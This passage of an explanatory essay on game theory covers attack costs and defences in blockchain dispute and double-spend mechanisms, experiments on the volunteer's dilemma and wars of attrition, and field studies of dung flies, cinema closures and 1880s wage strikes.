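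Honest challengers may also lose money when only one of them can win. If the fraudster sells the first place in the queue, he can outbid everyone at no cost, since he pays himself. If the block builder sells it, competition drives the price up to almost the whole reward, so the winner doesn't recover the cost of checking. Lee and colleagues recommend rewarding all successful challengers, which makes first place nearly worthless. But this can cost more than rewarding one. If each of ten challengers spends 2 on checking and 3 on proving the fraud, the rewards have to total at least 50. If a fair draw picked a single winner, 23 would be enough, because only the winner would pay for the proof.

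An attacker might also bribe Ethereum's block proposers to leave out the defender's moves until time runs out. In the basic model of Berger and colleagues, the defender has to get N moves into T blocks. Each block is an auction in which the higher bid wins and only the winner pays. But an attacker who wins thousands of blocks and then loses the dispute doesn't get the bribes back, which makes the dispute as a whole more like a war of attrition.

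A defender with a budget of D can bid D/N every time. To stop her, the attacker has to match this bid in T − N + 1 blocks, so he needs a budget of at least

D × (T − N + 1)/N

A challenge period in BoLD lasts about 50,000 blocks, and the defender needs to make at most about 60 moves, so about $12 million is enough to hold off an attacker with $10 billion. This assumes, in the attacker's favour, that he always sees the defender's bid before bidding. An estimated 2 percent of proposers use default software that makes bribery much more expensive. When they are taken into account, the defender needs only about $5.6 million.

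### Changing the rules of the ledger

BoLD makes defence cheaper, but a ledger's rules can also make attacks less profitable without any action by the victim. Aronoff and Ardis propose such a rule, ADESS, for double-spend attacks. An attacker's chain must appear late, and under ADESS a late chain replaces the original only if it has 1 + ξ times as many blocks since the split, where ξ is the penalty. The attacker needs extra hashrate to build blocks that quickly. If the mining puzzle's difficulty adjusts to his pace after every block, his hashrate must grow by a factor of 1 + ξ with each block.

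In the earlier example, the attack targets a $10,000 payment, the block reward is $500 and the escrow period is 20 blocks. If the prices of hashrate and the coin stay constant, the attack has no net cost under the standard rules. With a 10 percent penalty, the attacker needs 22 blocks, which cost him as much as 71.4 blocks at the normal price. He earns only 22 rewards, so the attack costs him $24,700, more than the $10,000 he steals. A 5 percent penalty would cost him only about $7,400, which isn't enough to stop him.

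Aronoff and Ardis prove that a large enough penalty makes an attack on a payment of any size unprofitable. But the exponential cost depends on how often the puzzle's difficulty adjusts. Bitcoin's adjusts only every 2,016 blocks, and an attacker who finishes between adjustments can recover the extra cost from block rewards. A computer that was offline when the chains split also cannot determine which chain came first, and network delays could leave participants permanently divided over which one to accept.

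The checkpoint rule of Ebrahimi and colleagues makes a chain that splits off too early worthless instead of expensive. Disputes over blocks after the checkpoint require another rule, because a powerful miner may prefer a shorter chain on which he has more money. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' equilibrium, miners add to the chain whose coin holders have the most total mining power. Until they settle on one chain, they may add only blocks without transactions, because a miner could otherwise bribe others to support his chain by including small payments to them.

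A third proposal, made in *Majority is Not Required* (Georghiades, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), is for miners to limit the total value of the payments in each block so that an attacker can expect no profit. The attacker has less than half of the mining power, so an attack may fail. In the paper's model, an attacker with a quarter of the power would succeed about 2.4 percent of the time against six blocks of confirmation. Ignoring any block rewards the attacker might earn, a block could therefore safely carry payments worth about 41 times the cost of an attempt. In the paper's simulations, miners who took the attacker into account became richer than those who only chose the highest fees, because a successful attack also wipes out honest miners' rewards. The limit doesn't require victims to watch the ledger or strike back, but it makes large payments harder to send.

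### Comparing the games

| Game | Who pays | Does payment end or prolong the game? | Does the non-payer benefit? | Where the money goes | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | One player is enough, but several may pay | Ends it | Yes, in full | Into doing the job | One player volunteers, or all randomise and perhaps nobody does |
| War of attrition | Both, until one quits | Prolongs it | No | Lost in the contest | One side quits at once, or they fight for a random length of time |
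| Retaliation game | Attacker and defender, in turn | Prolongs it if the other side strikes back | No | Into hashrate, partly offset by block rewards | The side with the last profitable move wins without a fight; if there is no such move, as in the war of attrition |
| Bribes due only on success | The winner | Ends it once a miner accepts | No | To miners | Offers rise until one side can't profitably match the other |
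| Doubling bonds | Both post bonds, but only the loser ends up paying | Prolongs it if the other side posts a larger bond | No | To the winner | The side more confident of the ruling continues; without a judge, the richer side wins |
| Fraud challenge under BoLD | The defender pays first and recovers most of it; the attacker loses his bonds | Ends it if the defender can afford every move | Yes, after a delay | Mostly to a common treasury | Fraud doesn't pay if somebody is sure to check, but users may leave the checking to each other |

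## Experiments on volunteering, waiting and fighting

Most of the experiments below pay small sums for quick decisions, and more of them concern volunteering than fighting.

### Group size and noisy choices

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Each player received 1 if anybody in the group volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, so having a volunteer was worth U = 0.8 to each player. Volunteering cost K = 0.2, so K/U was 0.25.

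People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. But larger groups also failed less often, contrary to the prediction. On average, volunteering rates were closer to one half than the equilibrium rates, so people volunteered less often than predicted in pairs and more often than predicted in large groups.

Goeree and colleagues explained this with a model called quantal response equilibrium, which Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, had applied to several yes-or-no decisions, including whether to vote. Players in this model make mistakes, but they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. They also have accurate beliefs about how often the others volunteer, mistakes included. In the usual version, each player volunteers with probability

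p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(U × q^(N−1) − K)))

where q = 1 − p is the probability that a player refrains. The expression U × q^(N−1) − K is what a player can expect to gain by volunteering, since she always pays K and secures U only if nobody else would have acted. The number λ measures how strongly she responds to this gain. If λ is zero, she might as well toss a coin. As λ grows, her behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium.

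Goeree and colleagues estimated λ at 11.0. Bland's online chapter *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports an estimate of 11.1 from the same data, using a different statistical method. The next table compares the mixed equilibrium with Bland's fitted model.

| Players | Each volunteers, equilibrium | Each volunteers, noisy model | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, noisy model |
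|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Noise moves every volunteering rate towards one half. In a group of three the equilibrium rate is already one half, so noise changes nothing. In a group of twelve it raises the rate from 12 to 20 percent, although a player loses about 0.13 on average by volunteering. At this λ, even a player who was certain that somebody else would act would volunteer about 10 percent of the time, so a very large group is almost sure to have a volunteer.

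The model fits the results for five group sizes with one parameter, but that parameter is estimated from the same data, and the model doesn't explain why people make mistakes. Individuals also differed more than the model predicts. Goeree and colleagues tried two extensions. In one, people get different amounts of warm glow from volunteering, and in the other, they dislike volunteering when somebody else has volunteered too. In Bland's estimates, the average rates predicted by the two versions never differ by more than four percentage points, so group averages can't distinguish the two motives.

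Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups in *Yes, I'll do it*. She linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and had 648 people each make a single decision. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost €5 or €8.

| Players | Cost | Each volunteers, equilibrium | Each volunteers, observed | Groups with a volunteer, equilibrium | Groups with a volunteer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
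| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | All 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 2% | 23% | 51% | The only one |
| 103 | €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | The only one |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| 15 | €8 | 1.6% | 11% | 21% | All 6 |
| 39 | €8 | 0.6% | 23% | 20% | The only one |
| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | The only one |

In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each to volunteer, although one volunteer was enough. Groups of 15 or more still earned between 83 and 96 percent of the largest possible total, because each extra volunteer cost the group only €5 or €8, while a failure would have cost every member €10. At the higher cost, groups of 15 earned more than four times what the mixed equilibrium predicts. Groups of three earned only 61 percent of the largest possible total at the lower cost and 34 percent at the higher.

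The higher cost clearly discouraged volunteering only in the groups of three. This fits the noisy-choice model poorly. If noise alone explains why about 21 percent volunteered in the larger groups at a cost of €5, the same λ implies that about 11 percent would volunteer at €8. That matches the rate in the groups of 15 but not in the two larger groups, although the rate for the group of 39 is a rough estimate because it had only nine volunteers.

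Kopányi-Peuker asked people afterwards why they had volunteered. They agreed more strongly that they wanted to secure their own earnings than that they wanted to make everybody better off. Securing one's own earnings is a sensible reason to volunteer in a group of three, but in a group of 103 it makes sense only to someone who badly underestimates how many others will volunteer. Economics students volunteered less often than others, which largely accounts for the lower rates in Amsterdam.

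The experiment can't show whether people would learn to leave volunteering to others, since they decided only once, at the end of a session about something else. It also had only one group at each of the two largest sizes for each cost of volunteering. However, according to Kopányi-Peuker, Franzen (1995) also found too much volunteering and no steady decline as group size increased, using questionnaire decisions from 203 people who each had between 1 and 100 co-players.

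### Unequal and unknown costs

In the equilibrium where everyone randomises, the swimmer at the lake is the least likely to jump in. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, tested this kind of prediction with 144 undergraduates in Los Angeles. The students played 24 rounds in pairs or groups of six, with new partners each time. If anyone volunteered, every member received $1, and each person's cost of volunteering in a given round was either 20 or 60 cents. Players knew the costs drawn in their group in some sessions and only their own cost in others.

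The next table covers the sessions with known costs. In the groups of six, either all players had the same cost or three had a low cost and three had a high cost. The predictions for unequal costs come from the equilibrium in which high-cost players never volunteer.

| Player's situation | Pairs, predicted | Pairs, observed | Groups of six, predicted | Groups of six, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
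| Everyone has a low cost | 80% | 51% | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone has a high cost | 40% | 37% | 10% | 21% |
| Own cost low, others' partly or all high | 100% | 92% | 55% | 53% |
| Own cost high, others' partly or all low | 0% | 16% | 0% | 6.5% |

In the equilibrium where both members of an unequal pair randomise, the low-cost player volunteers 40 percent of the time and the high-cost player, paradoxically, 80 percent. The observed rates were 92 and 16 percent, so this equilibrium predicted behaviour very poorly. Most pairs used the difference in costs to settle who should act, without talking to each other.

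When both players had a low cost, they had no cost difference to go by. Each volunteered about half the time, far less often than the predicted 80 percent. At that rate, about 24 percent of these pairs would have no volunteer, compared with a predicted 4 percent. A pair could therefore do better when one member's cost was three times as high, because it was then obvious who should volunteer.

Hiding the other players' costs raised the overall volunteering rate from 37.5 to 46.5 percent, with increases of about nine points in both pairs and groups of six. Healy and Pate's equilibria imply that the rate should fall from 55 to 50 percent in pairs and rise from 23 to 28 percent in groups of six.

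Participants volunteered more when they didn't know the others' costs, but they earned $2.42 less, out of typical earnings of about $20, after allowing for group size and personal characteristics. Many of the volunteers were unnecessary or had the higher cost. In pairs where both players had a low cost, the volunteering rate rose from 51 to 80 percent, so nearly two-thirds of those pairs would have had two volunteers. In unequal pairs, uncertainty led the low-cost player to volunteer less often, at 77 percent, and the high-cost player more often, at 38 percent.

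Costs changed from round to round, so every participant faced both cost levels. This may have made people pay more attention to cost than they would in a single decision. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, each person saw only one cost, and it made little difference except in the smallest groups. Healy and Pate give a similar reason why another one-shot experiment, by Hillenbrand and Winter, found no effect of cost. They add that its two costs, €4 and €5, were close together.

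### Volunteers at work

For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) advertised a job on a German crowdworking site without calling it an experiment. Workers earned €0.90 for rating 30 comments from an online forum, partly for hate speech, and took 14.5 minutes on average. They then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anybody volunteered, every member would get a €0.90 bonus. Workers couldn't see whether anyone else had volunteered.

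The volunteering rate was between 51 and 55 percent in teams of 3, 30 and 300, with no significant differences. A repeat of the experiment with 2,733 workers gave rates between 52 and 55 percent. Afterwards, 93 percent of workers correctly recalled the size of their team, so they hadn't overlooked it. At these rates, a team of 300 would have more than 150 volunteers, who would together spend about 37 hours on a job that one person could do in 15 minutes.

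Workers in two control groups also chose whether to do the extra work, but their bonus did not depend on a team. In the group where workers got the bonus only for doing the work themselves, 68 percent did it, compared with 27 percent in the group with no bonus. Most workers therefore preferred not to do the task without a bonus, and some left it to others when they could.

The result for large teams is also odd when compared with the control groups. In a team of 300, it was practically certain that someone would volunteer, so an extra volunteer earned nobody any money. Financially, these workers were in the same position as workers who were offered no bonus, yet about twice as many volunteered. Noisy choice alone can't explain this, because in that model people choose the less profitable action less than half the time.

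Mistaken beliefs may explain some of the volunteering. On average, workers in teams of 300 thought there was a 71 percent chance that at least one other person would volunteer. Volunteering was more reasonable if they thought their own decision might matter. But that reasoning would make workers less likely to volunteer the more confident they were that someone else would. Instead, a worker whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher was 5 percentage points more likely to volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look lazy, to themselves or to the employer, when they think their colleagues are doing their share. People who intend to volunteer may also assume others are like them. The experiment didn't manipulate beliefs, so it can't separate these explanations.

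In a follow-up with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some participants that researchers would use the volunteer's ratings and told others that nobody would. Among those told the ratings would be used, 73 percent volunteered in teams of 3 and 64 percent in teams of 30, which is not a significant difference. Among the others, the rate was significantly lower in the larger teams, at 55 percent compared with 72 percent in teams of 3. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that a worthwhile task may keep people from thinking strategically about group size.

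This evidence is weak. Volunteering fell with group size in both conditions, by 9 percentage points in one and 17 in the other. If the four experimental groups had about the same number of workers, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 10, so chance could easily have produced it. It would take a larger experiment to show that purpose changes the effect of group size. Even when the work was pointless, more than half of the workers in teams of 30 volunteered.

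### Waiting for a volunteer

Otsubo and Rapoport tested a waiting game in groups of nine. According to Kopányi-Peuker, their participants volunteered earlier than the theory predicts, and the cost of volunteering affected them in the predicted direction. She also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, and the rest let the time run out. In two-thirds of the successful groups, somebody invested only at the last moment.

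*Volunteering a Public Service*, by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004), tested whether backward induction predicts who gives in. As in the example of the shared flat, three players with different payoffs could wait for each other, and each knew the others' payoffs. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, one particular player volunteers immediately. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) report in *War of Attrition* that this player volunteered only 41 percent of the time in the experiment, while a random guess would identify the volunteer 33 percent of the time. Players also waited, although nobody waits in the equilibrium.

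The result doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Some players may not have worked backwards from the end. Others may have done so correctly but doubted that their partners had, in which case waiting could be sensible.

Bergstrom and colleagues used a waiting game to find people who want to be the one who helps. Everyone in a group of two to eight received $10, except for one member who received nothing. For 30 seconds, any of the others could offer to give up a small sum to help. If that sum was $1, the member with nothing would get $9, and if it was $4, they would get $6. Only the first volunteer paid, and the computer chose at random if several tied. Participants didn't learn until later whether anyone else had volunteered, so the researchers could record what everybody would have done.

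Someone who wants the job done but would rather not pay should volunteer at the last possible moment. Someone who wants to be the helper should volunteer at the first. The proportion who chose the first moment varied with the price of helping and with whether the group would learn who had paid:

| Cost of helping | Anonymous | Helper named at the end |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 22% | 36% |
| $4 | 15% | 19% |

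These proportions didn't vary significantly with group size, as one would expect of people who don't care whether others are available. Even if only 15 percent of people are like this, a group of thirty potential helpers will almost certainly include at least one, so random mistakes aren't the only possible reason large groups so rarely fail.

People who had joined a bone marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely to volunteer at the first moment, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Blood donors were no more likely to volunteer at the first moment, but were 10 points more likely to do so at the last. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that blood donors tend to step in when they think supplies would otherwise run short.

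The classification isn't perfect. The researchers asked early volunteers whether they would rather pay or let another volunteer pay. When helping was anonymous or cost only $1, more than three-quarters said they would rather pay. When it cost $4 and the group would learn the helper's name, only about half did. The rest may have volunteered promptly because they thought it was right, while hoping someone else would pay. The experiment also differs from the standard volunteer's dilemma because the money went to a person in need instead of to the whole group. Waiting cost nothing, so the results don't indicate how long people would hold out if delay were expensive.

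### Fights in the laboratory

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran a war of attrition with private costs at the University of Mannheim. Two people competed for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro, and each paid a fixed amount per second until one of them quit. In the main version, each player's cost was equally likely to be anything between 2.2 and 4.4 points per second, and only that player knew it. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player with a cost of 3.3 should quit after 18 seconds, while a player with a cost of 2.64 should stay for 50 seconds and spend 132 points, more than the prize is worth.

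As predicted, players with higher costs quit sooner. But overall, people quit about 18 percent earlier than predicted, and the two sides together spent about 21 percent less than predicted. In another version, players fixed a limit in advance instead of watching a clock. Their limits were about 8 percent below the prediction, which is within the margin of error, but their total spending was significantly below it.

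Hörisch and Kirchkamp considered whether opponents were cooperating, since most pairs met six times in a row. But players who got a new opponent every round quit just as early. Behaviour also didn't change noticeably over the 24 rounds. Risk aversion could also explain early quitting, since in theory people who dislike risk should quit sooner. It doesn't explain why a visible clock would make them quit sooner than a limit set in advance, but the difference between the 18 and 8 percent estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

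They also tested an all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder wins but both players pay their full bids, unlike in a war of attrition. Bids in the all-pay auction were about 13 percent above the prediction, but this difference was also within the margin of error.

The evidence for overbidding therefore comes mainly from other experiments. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier studies of all-pay auctions. Four of these, all with at least four bidders per auction, found significant overbidding. The fifth had two bidders and found no significant deviation, much like Hörisch and Kirchkamp's own two-person auction. The number of players may thus explain some of the contrast between too little fighting in wars of attrition and too much in all-pay auctions. However, several studies found that even pairs overspend in contests where a higher bid improves the chance of winning but does not guarantee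 it.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp describe the dollar auction as a famous variant of the all-pay auction. The experiments they list are still a poor substitute for it, because bidders chose their bids without seeing a rival's. They may have bid too much, but they couldn't have been drawn into raising their bids step by step. Bidders did face that temptation at Shubik's parties, but he ran those auctions to entertain guests and not as controlled experiments.

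Oprea and colleagues found behaviour much closer to equilibrium. Their 190 participants were paired as managers of two firms in a market with room for one. Each firm took in 100 points per second while both stayed, and 400 if it was alone. Each also had a private running cost, and the round had a 1 percent chance of ending every second. Participants played 20 rounds with changing opponents and earned about $15 on average. That makes about 1,900 contests, or 3,800 if each is counted once per player, as the paper apparently does.

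Costs were between 95 and 405 points in half the sessions and between 40 and 460 in the other half. A firm with a cost below 100 made money even while it shared the market, so it had no reason to leave. The chance of meeting such a firm was about 2 percent with the narrower range and 14 percent with the wider one. This possibility ensures that there is only one symmetric equilibrium, which differs between the two ranges. A firm with a cost of 250 should hold out for about 30 seconds under the narrower range and about 23 under the wider one, where its rival is more likely never to leave.

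In the last ten rounds, the firm with the higher cost left first in 76 percent of contests and the other firm in 18 percent. In the rest, the round ended before either left. When the costs were far apart, the firm with the higher cost nearly always left first. Contests were shorter under the wider range, as predicted, and the median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero.

Early and late exits can balance, so a median of zero doesn't show that everybody played the equilibrium. Exact timing also mattered little, since most of the typical exit times that Oprea and colleagues plotted would have earned a player more than 95 percent of the payoff from a best reply. Because a contest ends when one firm leaves, the data contain little information about how long the lowest-cost firms would have stayed.

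In half of the sessions, firms that stayed too long lost money from their balance. In the others, they missed out on money they could have earned elsewhere. Oprea and colleagues found no significant difference in when firms left, although people often react more strongly to losses than to missed gains, which would have made them leave earlier when their balance was falling. The researchers didn't test whether players who had already lost a lot kept fighting for that reason, so we can't tell from the experiment whether sunk costs prolong fights.

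The two war of attrition experiments may disagree partly because they measured success differently. In the Mannheim experiment, both players always lost money by staying, and in that case the theory allows many equilibria. The 18 percent shortfall is measured from the symmetric one. Oprea and colleagues had only one equilibrium to test, and they excluded the first ten rounds and any rounds too short for the predicted exit to occur. Experience is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because players in Mannheim didn't change their behavior over 24 rounds.

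### Where equilibrium works

Equilibrium models are best at predicting who will volunteer or quit when people's costs differ. Low-cost players usually volunteered when everyone could see the costs, and high-cost firms usually left the market first even though firms couldn't see each other's costs. A simple rule, such as giving up sooner when staying is expensive, would produce the same order of exit. The exit times in Oprea and colleagues' experiment are stronger evidence for the theory because such a rule doesn't predict specific times.

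The theory's predictions are least accurate for large groups of identical volunteers. In equilibrium these players are indifferent between volunteering and not, so they have no reason to keep to the equilibrium rate. They can easily volunteer a little more often, and in a large group that almost eliminates the chance that nobody volunteers. A firm with a private cost, by contrast, has one best time to leave. Indifference can't be the whole explanation, though, because players in pairs also had one best action when Healy and Pate hid the other player's cost. Even so, 36 percent of those with a high cost volunteered, although the theory predicted that none would.

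Practice seems to matter too. People clearly volunteered less often in larger groups in the experiments by Goeree and colleagues and by Healy and Pate, where they played 20 or more rounds. In most one-shot experiments, the rate of volunteering fell unevenly or not at all as groups grew. But the one-shot experiments also used much larger groups, and Kopányi-Peuker's rates at the lower cost fell between 3 and 15 players before levelling off. Only an experiment that repeated the game in groups of a hundred could separate the effect of practice from that of size.

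Backward induction has the least support. In its most direct test, it correctly predicted who would volunteer only slightly more often than random guessing would have. Neither war of attrition experiment gave players a known last profitable move, so neither tests the backward induction argument for why the attacker is deterred in the Retaliation game. An inexpensive test could give two people a shrinking prize, a fixed cost per turn and full knowledge of each other's payoffs, and vary which of them has the last profitable move.

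### The untested charge

None of these experiments changes only s, the charge on a player who doesn't volunteer. The closest is a control group in which Hillenbrand and colleagues paid the bonus only to workers who did the extra task. A worker who refused lost the whole benefit, as if s equaled U, and 68 percent did the task, compared with 53 percent in the teams. But these workers weren't playing a game, because their pay didn't depend on what anyone else did.

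Weesie and Franzen's questionnaire provides indirect evidence for pairs, since sharing the cost should affect their choices exactly as a charge of K/2 would. At the higher cost, sharing raised volunteering by much more than the theory predicted. But people may respond differently to a discount for helping than to a penalty for not helping.

A small change to the experiment by Goeree and colleagues would allow a direct test. In groups of six, each player who did not volunteer would lose 0.1 whenever somebody else did. In the mixed equilibrium, this would raise the individual volunteering rate from 24 to 32 percent and lower the chance that nobody volunteered from 19 to 10 percent. With the noise that Bland estimated, the rate would rise from 31 to 39 percent and the chance that nobody volunteered would fall from 11 to 5 percent.

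## Observed contests among animals, firms and blockchain users

Researchers set the prize and the cost of staying in when they run an experiment, but they have to estimate both for contests outside the laboratory. These estimates are often too rough to distinguish a war of attrition from other kinds of contest.

### Dung flies

Male dung flies look for females around fresh cattle droppings. After mating, a male guards the female while she lays her eggs, because the last male to mate with her fertilises about 80 percent of the eggs she has yet to lay. Other males attack the pair, and more than nine in ten leave almost immediately. But if an attacker gets hold of the female, he and the guarding male push and pull until one gives up. Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, timed 69 of these struggles, which lasted 28 seconds on average, and compared them with Maynard Smith's model.

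Parker and Thompson measured both the prize and the losses from struggling in eggs. A male can expect to fertilise about 0.23 eggs per minute spent around a dropping. A minute of struggling therefore loses him the equivalent of 0.23 eggs multiplied by k, the ratio of the energy he uses in struggling to the energy he uses in searching. Nobody had measured k, so they used the oxygen consumption of other insects in flight to estimate that it was between 5 and 100, probably towards the lower end. The prize is the number of eggs a male gains by winning, minus what he could have fertilised elsewhere in the same time and what he can expect to lose by struggling over the same female later. For a struggle during mating, the prize was between 12 and 22.5 eggs for either male.

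In the symmetric war of attrition, contest lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of V/(2c). The pooled lengths of the 69 struggles fit an exponential distribution well. Their average implies a prize worth between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs, depending on k, and this range overlaps with the direct estimates.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. The prize implied by the struggles rises with k while the direct estimate falls, so the two match at only one value of k. For the 29 struggles during mating that the guarding male won, that value is about 96. Parker and Thompson cite a 25-fold increase in oxygen use for a similar fly in flight. If k were 25, these struggles would imply a prize of about 3 eggs, while the direct estimate would be about 20, and real struggles would be much shorter than the model predicts.

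The fit also broke down when Parker and Thompson separated the struggles by type:

| Struggle | Number | Average length | Exponential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| During mating, guard wins | 29 | 17.0 seconds | Yes |
| During mating, attacker wins | 3 | Not given | Too few to test |
| During egg-laying, guard wins | 23 | 24.5 seconds | Only without one very long struggle |
| During egg-laying, attacker wins | 14 | 37.9 seconds | No |

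Guards won 52 of the 69 struggles, and struggles usually lasted longer when the attacker won. If both males drew their waiting times from the same distribution, each would win half the time, and the length of a struggle would not depend on who won.

The mixed equilibrium still doesn't fit the observations when the model allows for unequal prizes. During egg-laying, winning is worth 12 to 15 eggs to the guard but 3 to 9 to the attacker. If costs are equal, in this equilibrium the male with less to gain should win more often. Attackers should therefore win more than 60 percent of these struggles, but they won 38 percent.

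Parker and Thompson thought the males were assessing each other. A rule that the owner keeps the female would explain why most attackers leave at once, but not why males keep attacking or why some hold on. Holding on makes sense if males wrestle to find out which is stronger. Clear mismatches should end quickly, while evenly matched males might go on to fight something like a war of attrition. In the follow-up paper *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found that the attacker in a struggle is almost always the larger male, which fits this explanation.

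Contest lengths can help to show whether animals assess each other or simply wait, if researchers know the size of both animals. Suppose larger males can hold out longer. If each fights until he reaches his own limit, the length depends on the loser's size but not the winner's. If they assess each other, a loser of a given size should give up sooner against a larger winner. Shorter contests between males who differ more in size could fit either explanation, because small losers, who tire quickly, also tend to differ more from their opponents.

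### Cinemas after television

Flies can't report their costs, and firms often won't. An economist can still try to infer a firm's costs from when it closes.

As television spread through the United States in the 1950s, cinema audiences fell. Almost every cinema had a single screen, so it could only stay open at full size or close, and if it closed, its local rivals gained customers. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, used data from 1949 to 1955 on 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties with at most ten cinemas each. About 19 percent of the cinemas closed during that period.

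In Takahashi's model, each cinema owner knows how much she would save by closing and how much she could then earn elsewhere, but she doesn't know these amounts for her rivals. She may stay open at a loss in the hope that one of them will close first. Some cinemas may remain profitable whatever their rivals do, and this possibility leaves only one symmetric equilibrium.

A cinema that was alone in its county had no rival to outlast, so its closing date helped Takahashi estimate how quickly television reduced profits. The number of cinemas in each county in 1949 helped in estimating how much competitors reduced each other's profits. Takahashi then looked for the values that best reproduced both the number of cinemas and the pattern of closures.

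On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than they would have if a regulator had chosen the closing dates to maximise their total profit (Takahashi, 2015). In the median county, the delay cost the cinemas 4.9 percent of their profits. It did not necessarily harm society, since customers had more cinemas to choose from.

Nearly all of the 2.7-year delay would have occurred even if the owners had known each other's costs. A cinema that still makes a small profit stays open although it takes customers from the others, which accounts for 2.58 years. Uncertainty about rivals, which leads owners to stay open at a loss, adds only 0.10 years, or about five weeks, and eight weeks in counties with two cinemas. Attributing the whole delay to a war of attrition would therefore be misleading.

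Falling demand kept the loss-making part of the contest short, because waiting for a rival to close became more expensive while the profit from outlasting it shrank. When Takahashi simulated the same counties with constant demand, uncertainty delayed closures by more than a year on average, and by 1.8 years in counties with two cinemas.

The five-week figure is an estimate from the model. The directories list cinemas only once a year, with no list for 1953, so they can't be used to tell whether a cinema held out for five weeks. The model's fit is also hard to judge. Its simulations matched the number of closures in 83 percent of the counties with one cinema, but only 9.5 percent of those cinemas closed, and choosing that share of them to close at random would match about as often.

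Closures in the same county also tended to happen close together. In about three-quarters of the counties with at least two closures, the second came within two years of the first. A war of attrition can produce this pattern, because the last cinema to close has no rival left to wait for. So can a sharp fall in local demand, and Takahashi's model allows for both.

### Strikes over wages

On 23 June 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley went on strike against a wage cut. The mine owners didn't think the miners could hold out for long. The strike lasted almost ten months before the miners accepted the owners' terms. In *Wage Strikes in 1880s America*, Geraghty and Wiseman (2007) tested whether strikes like this one were wars of attrition in which neither side knew how long the other could last.

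Geraghty and Wiseman used strike records that the US Commissioner of Labor published in 1888. The records give wages before and after each strike but not the change that either side had demanded, so the sum in dispute is clear only if the side that wanted a change got it. They therefore kept only 1,108 of 2,113 wage strikes, which were the successful strikes for a raise and the failed strikes against a cut. They weighted the results to correct for the large share of successful strikes in this sample.

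When costs are private, a side with higher costs should give up sooner and lose more often. All seven cost measures fitted this prediction. Strikers were more likely to win when unskilled jobs paid well, unemployment was low, the strike began in spring or summer, and the wages they gave up were lower. They were also more likely to beat firms that had more output to lose, less capital per worker and a larger share of their workforce on strike. Strikes lasted longer when more money was at stake and when the two sides were evenly matched.

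These results count against the mixed equilibrium in which each side knows the other's costs. In that equilibrium, the side with higher costs paradoxically wins more often, but neither the dung flies nor the strikers and employers behaved that way.

The results are weaker evidence that the strikes were wars of attrition, since many theories of bargaining would also predict that the side that can hold out longer does better. One of the seven predictions is also open to doubt. Geraghty and Wiseman assumed that a firm with more capital per worker loses less in a strike because it depends less on labour. But they acknowledge that if idle machinery makes a strike more expensive, the same result counts against their model.

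The main rival explanation is screening, in which workers use a strike to find out what the employer can afford. They start with a high demand and gradually lower it, because a very profitable firm would have settled early. Daily wages after a strike were lower the longer it had lasted, but by less than 0.14 cents for each extra day. With 336 workers, the average employer would save less than 50 cents a day in wages by holding out for another day, and could lose up to $242 of output. Geraghty and Wiseman concluded that this saving was too small to explain why employers held out. In a war of attrition, by contrast, the employer gains the whole disputed sum when the workers give up.

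Card and Olson (1995), in *Bargaining Power, Strike Durations, and Wage Outcomes*, had already applied the war of attrition to these strikes, because most ended in outright victory or defeat. In an earlier version, *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes*, they found that longer strikes ended worse for workers. Screening would produce a similar pattern, but they attributed it to workers winning fewer of the long strikes.

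Fewer than 9 percent of strikes between 1881 and 1885 ended in compromise. Card and Olson suggested that many strikes were really about whether workers could bargain collectively, an issue that left no room for partial settlement. If so, compromise should have become more common once workers had that right. Geraghty and Wiseman found that it was 11 to 13 percentage points less common where the law recognised unions or workers had already won a strike.

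They blame distrust, thin profit margins and the lack of a neutral arbitrator. Offering a compromise could also make a side look weak. When a union representative asked about terms during an 1886 strike at a New Haven brass foundry, the employers refused any compromise, and the strikers surrendered the same day. By 1938–41, 36 percent of strikes ended in compromise, so a model that suits the 1880s may not suit later disputes.

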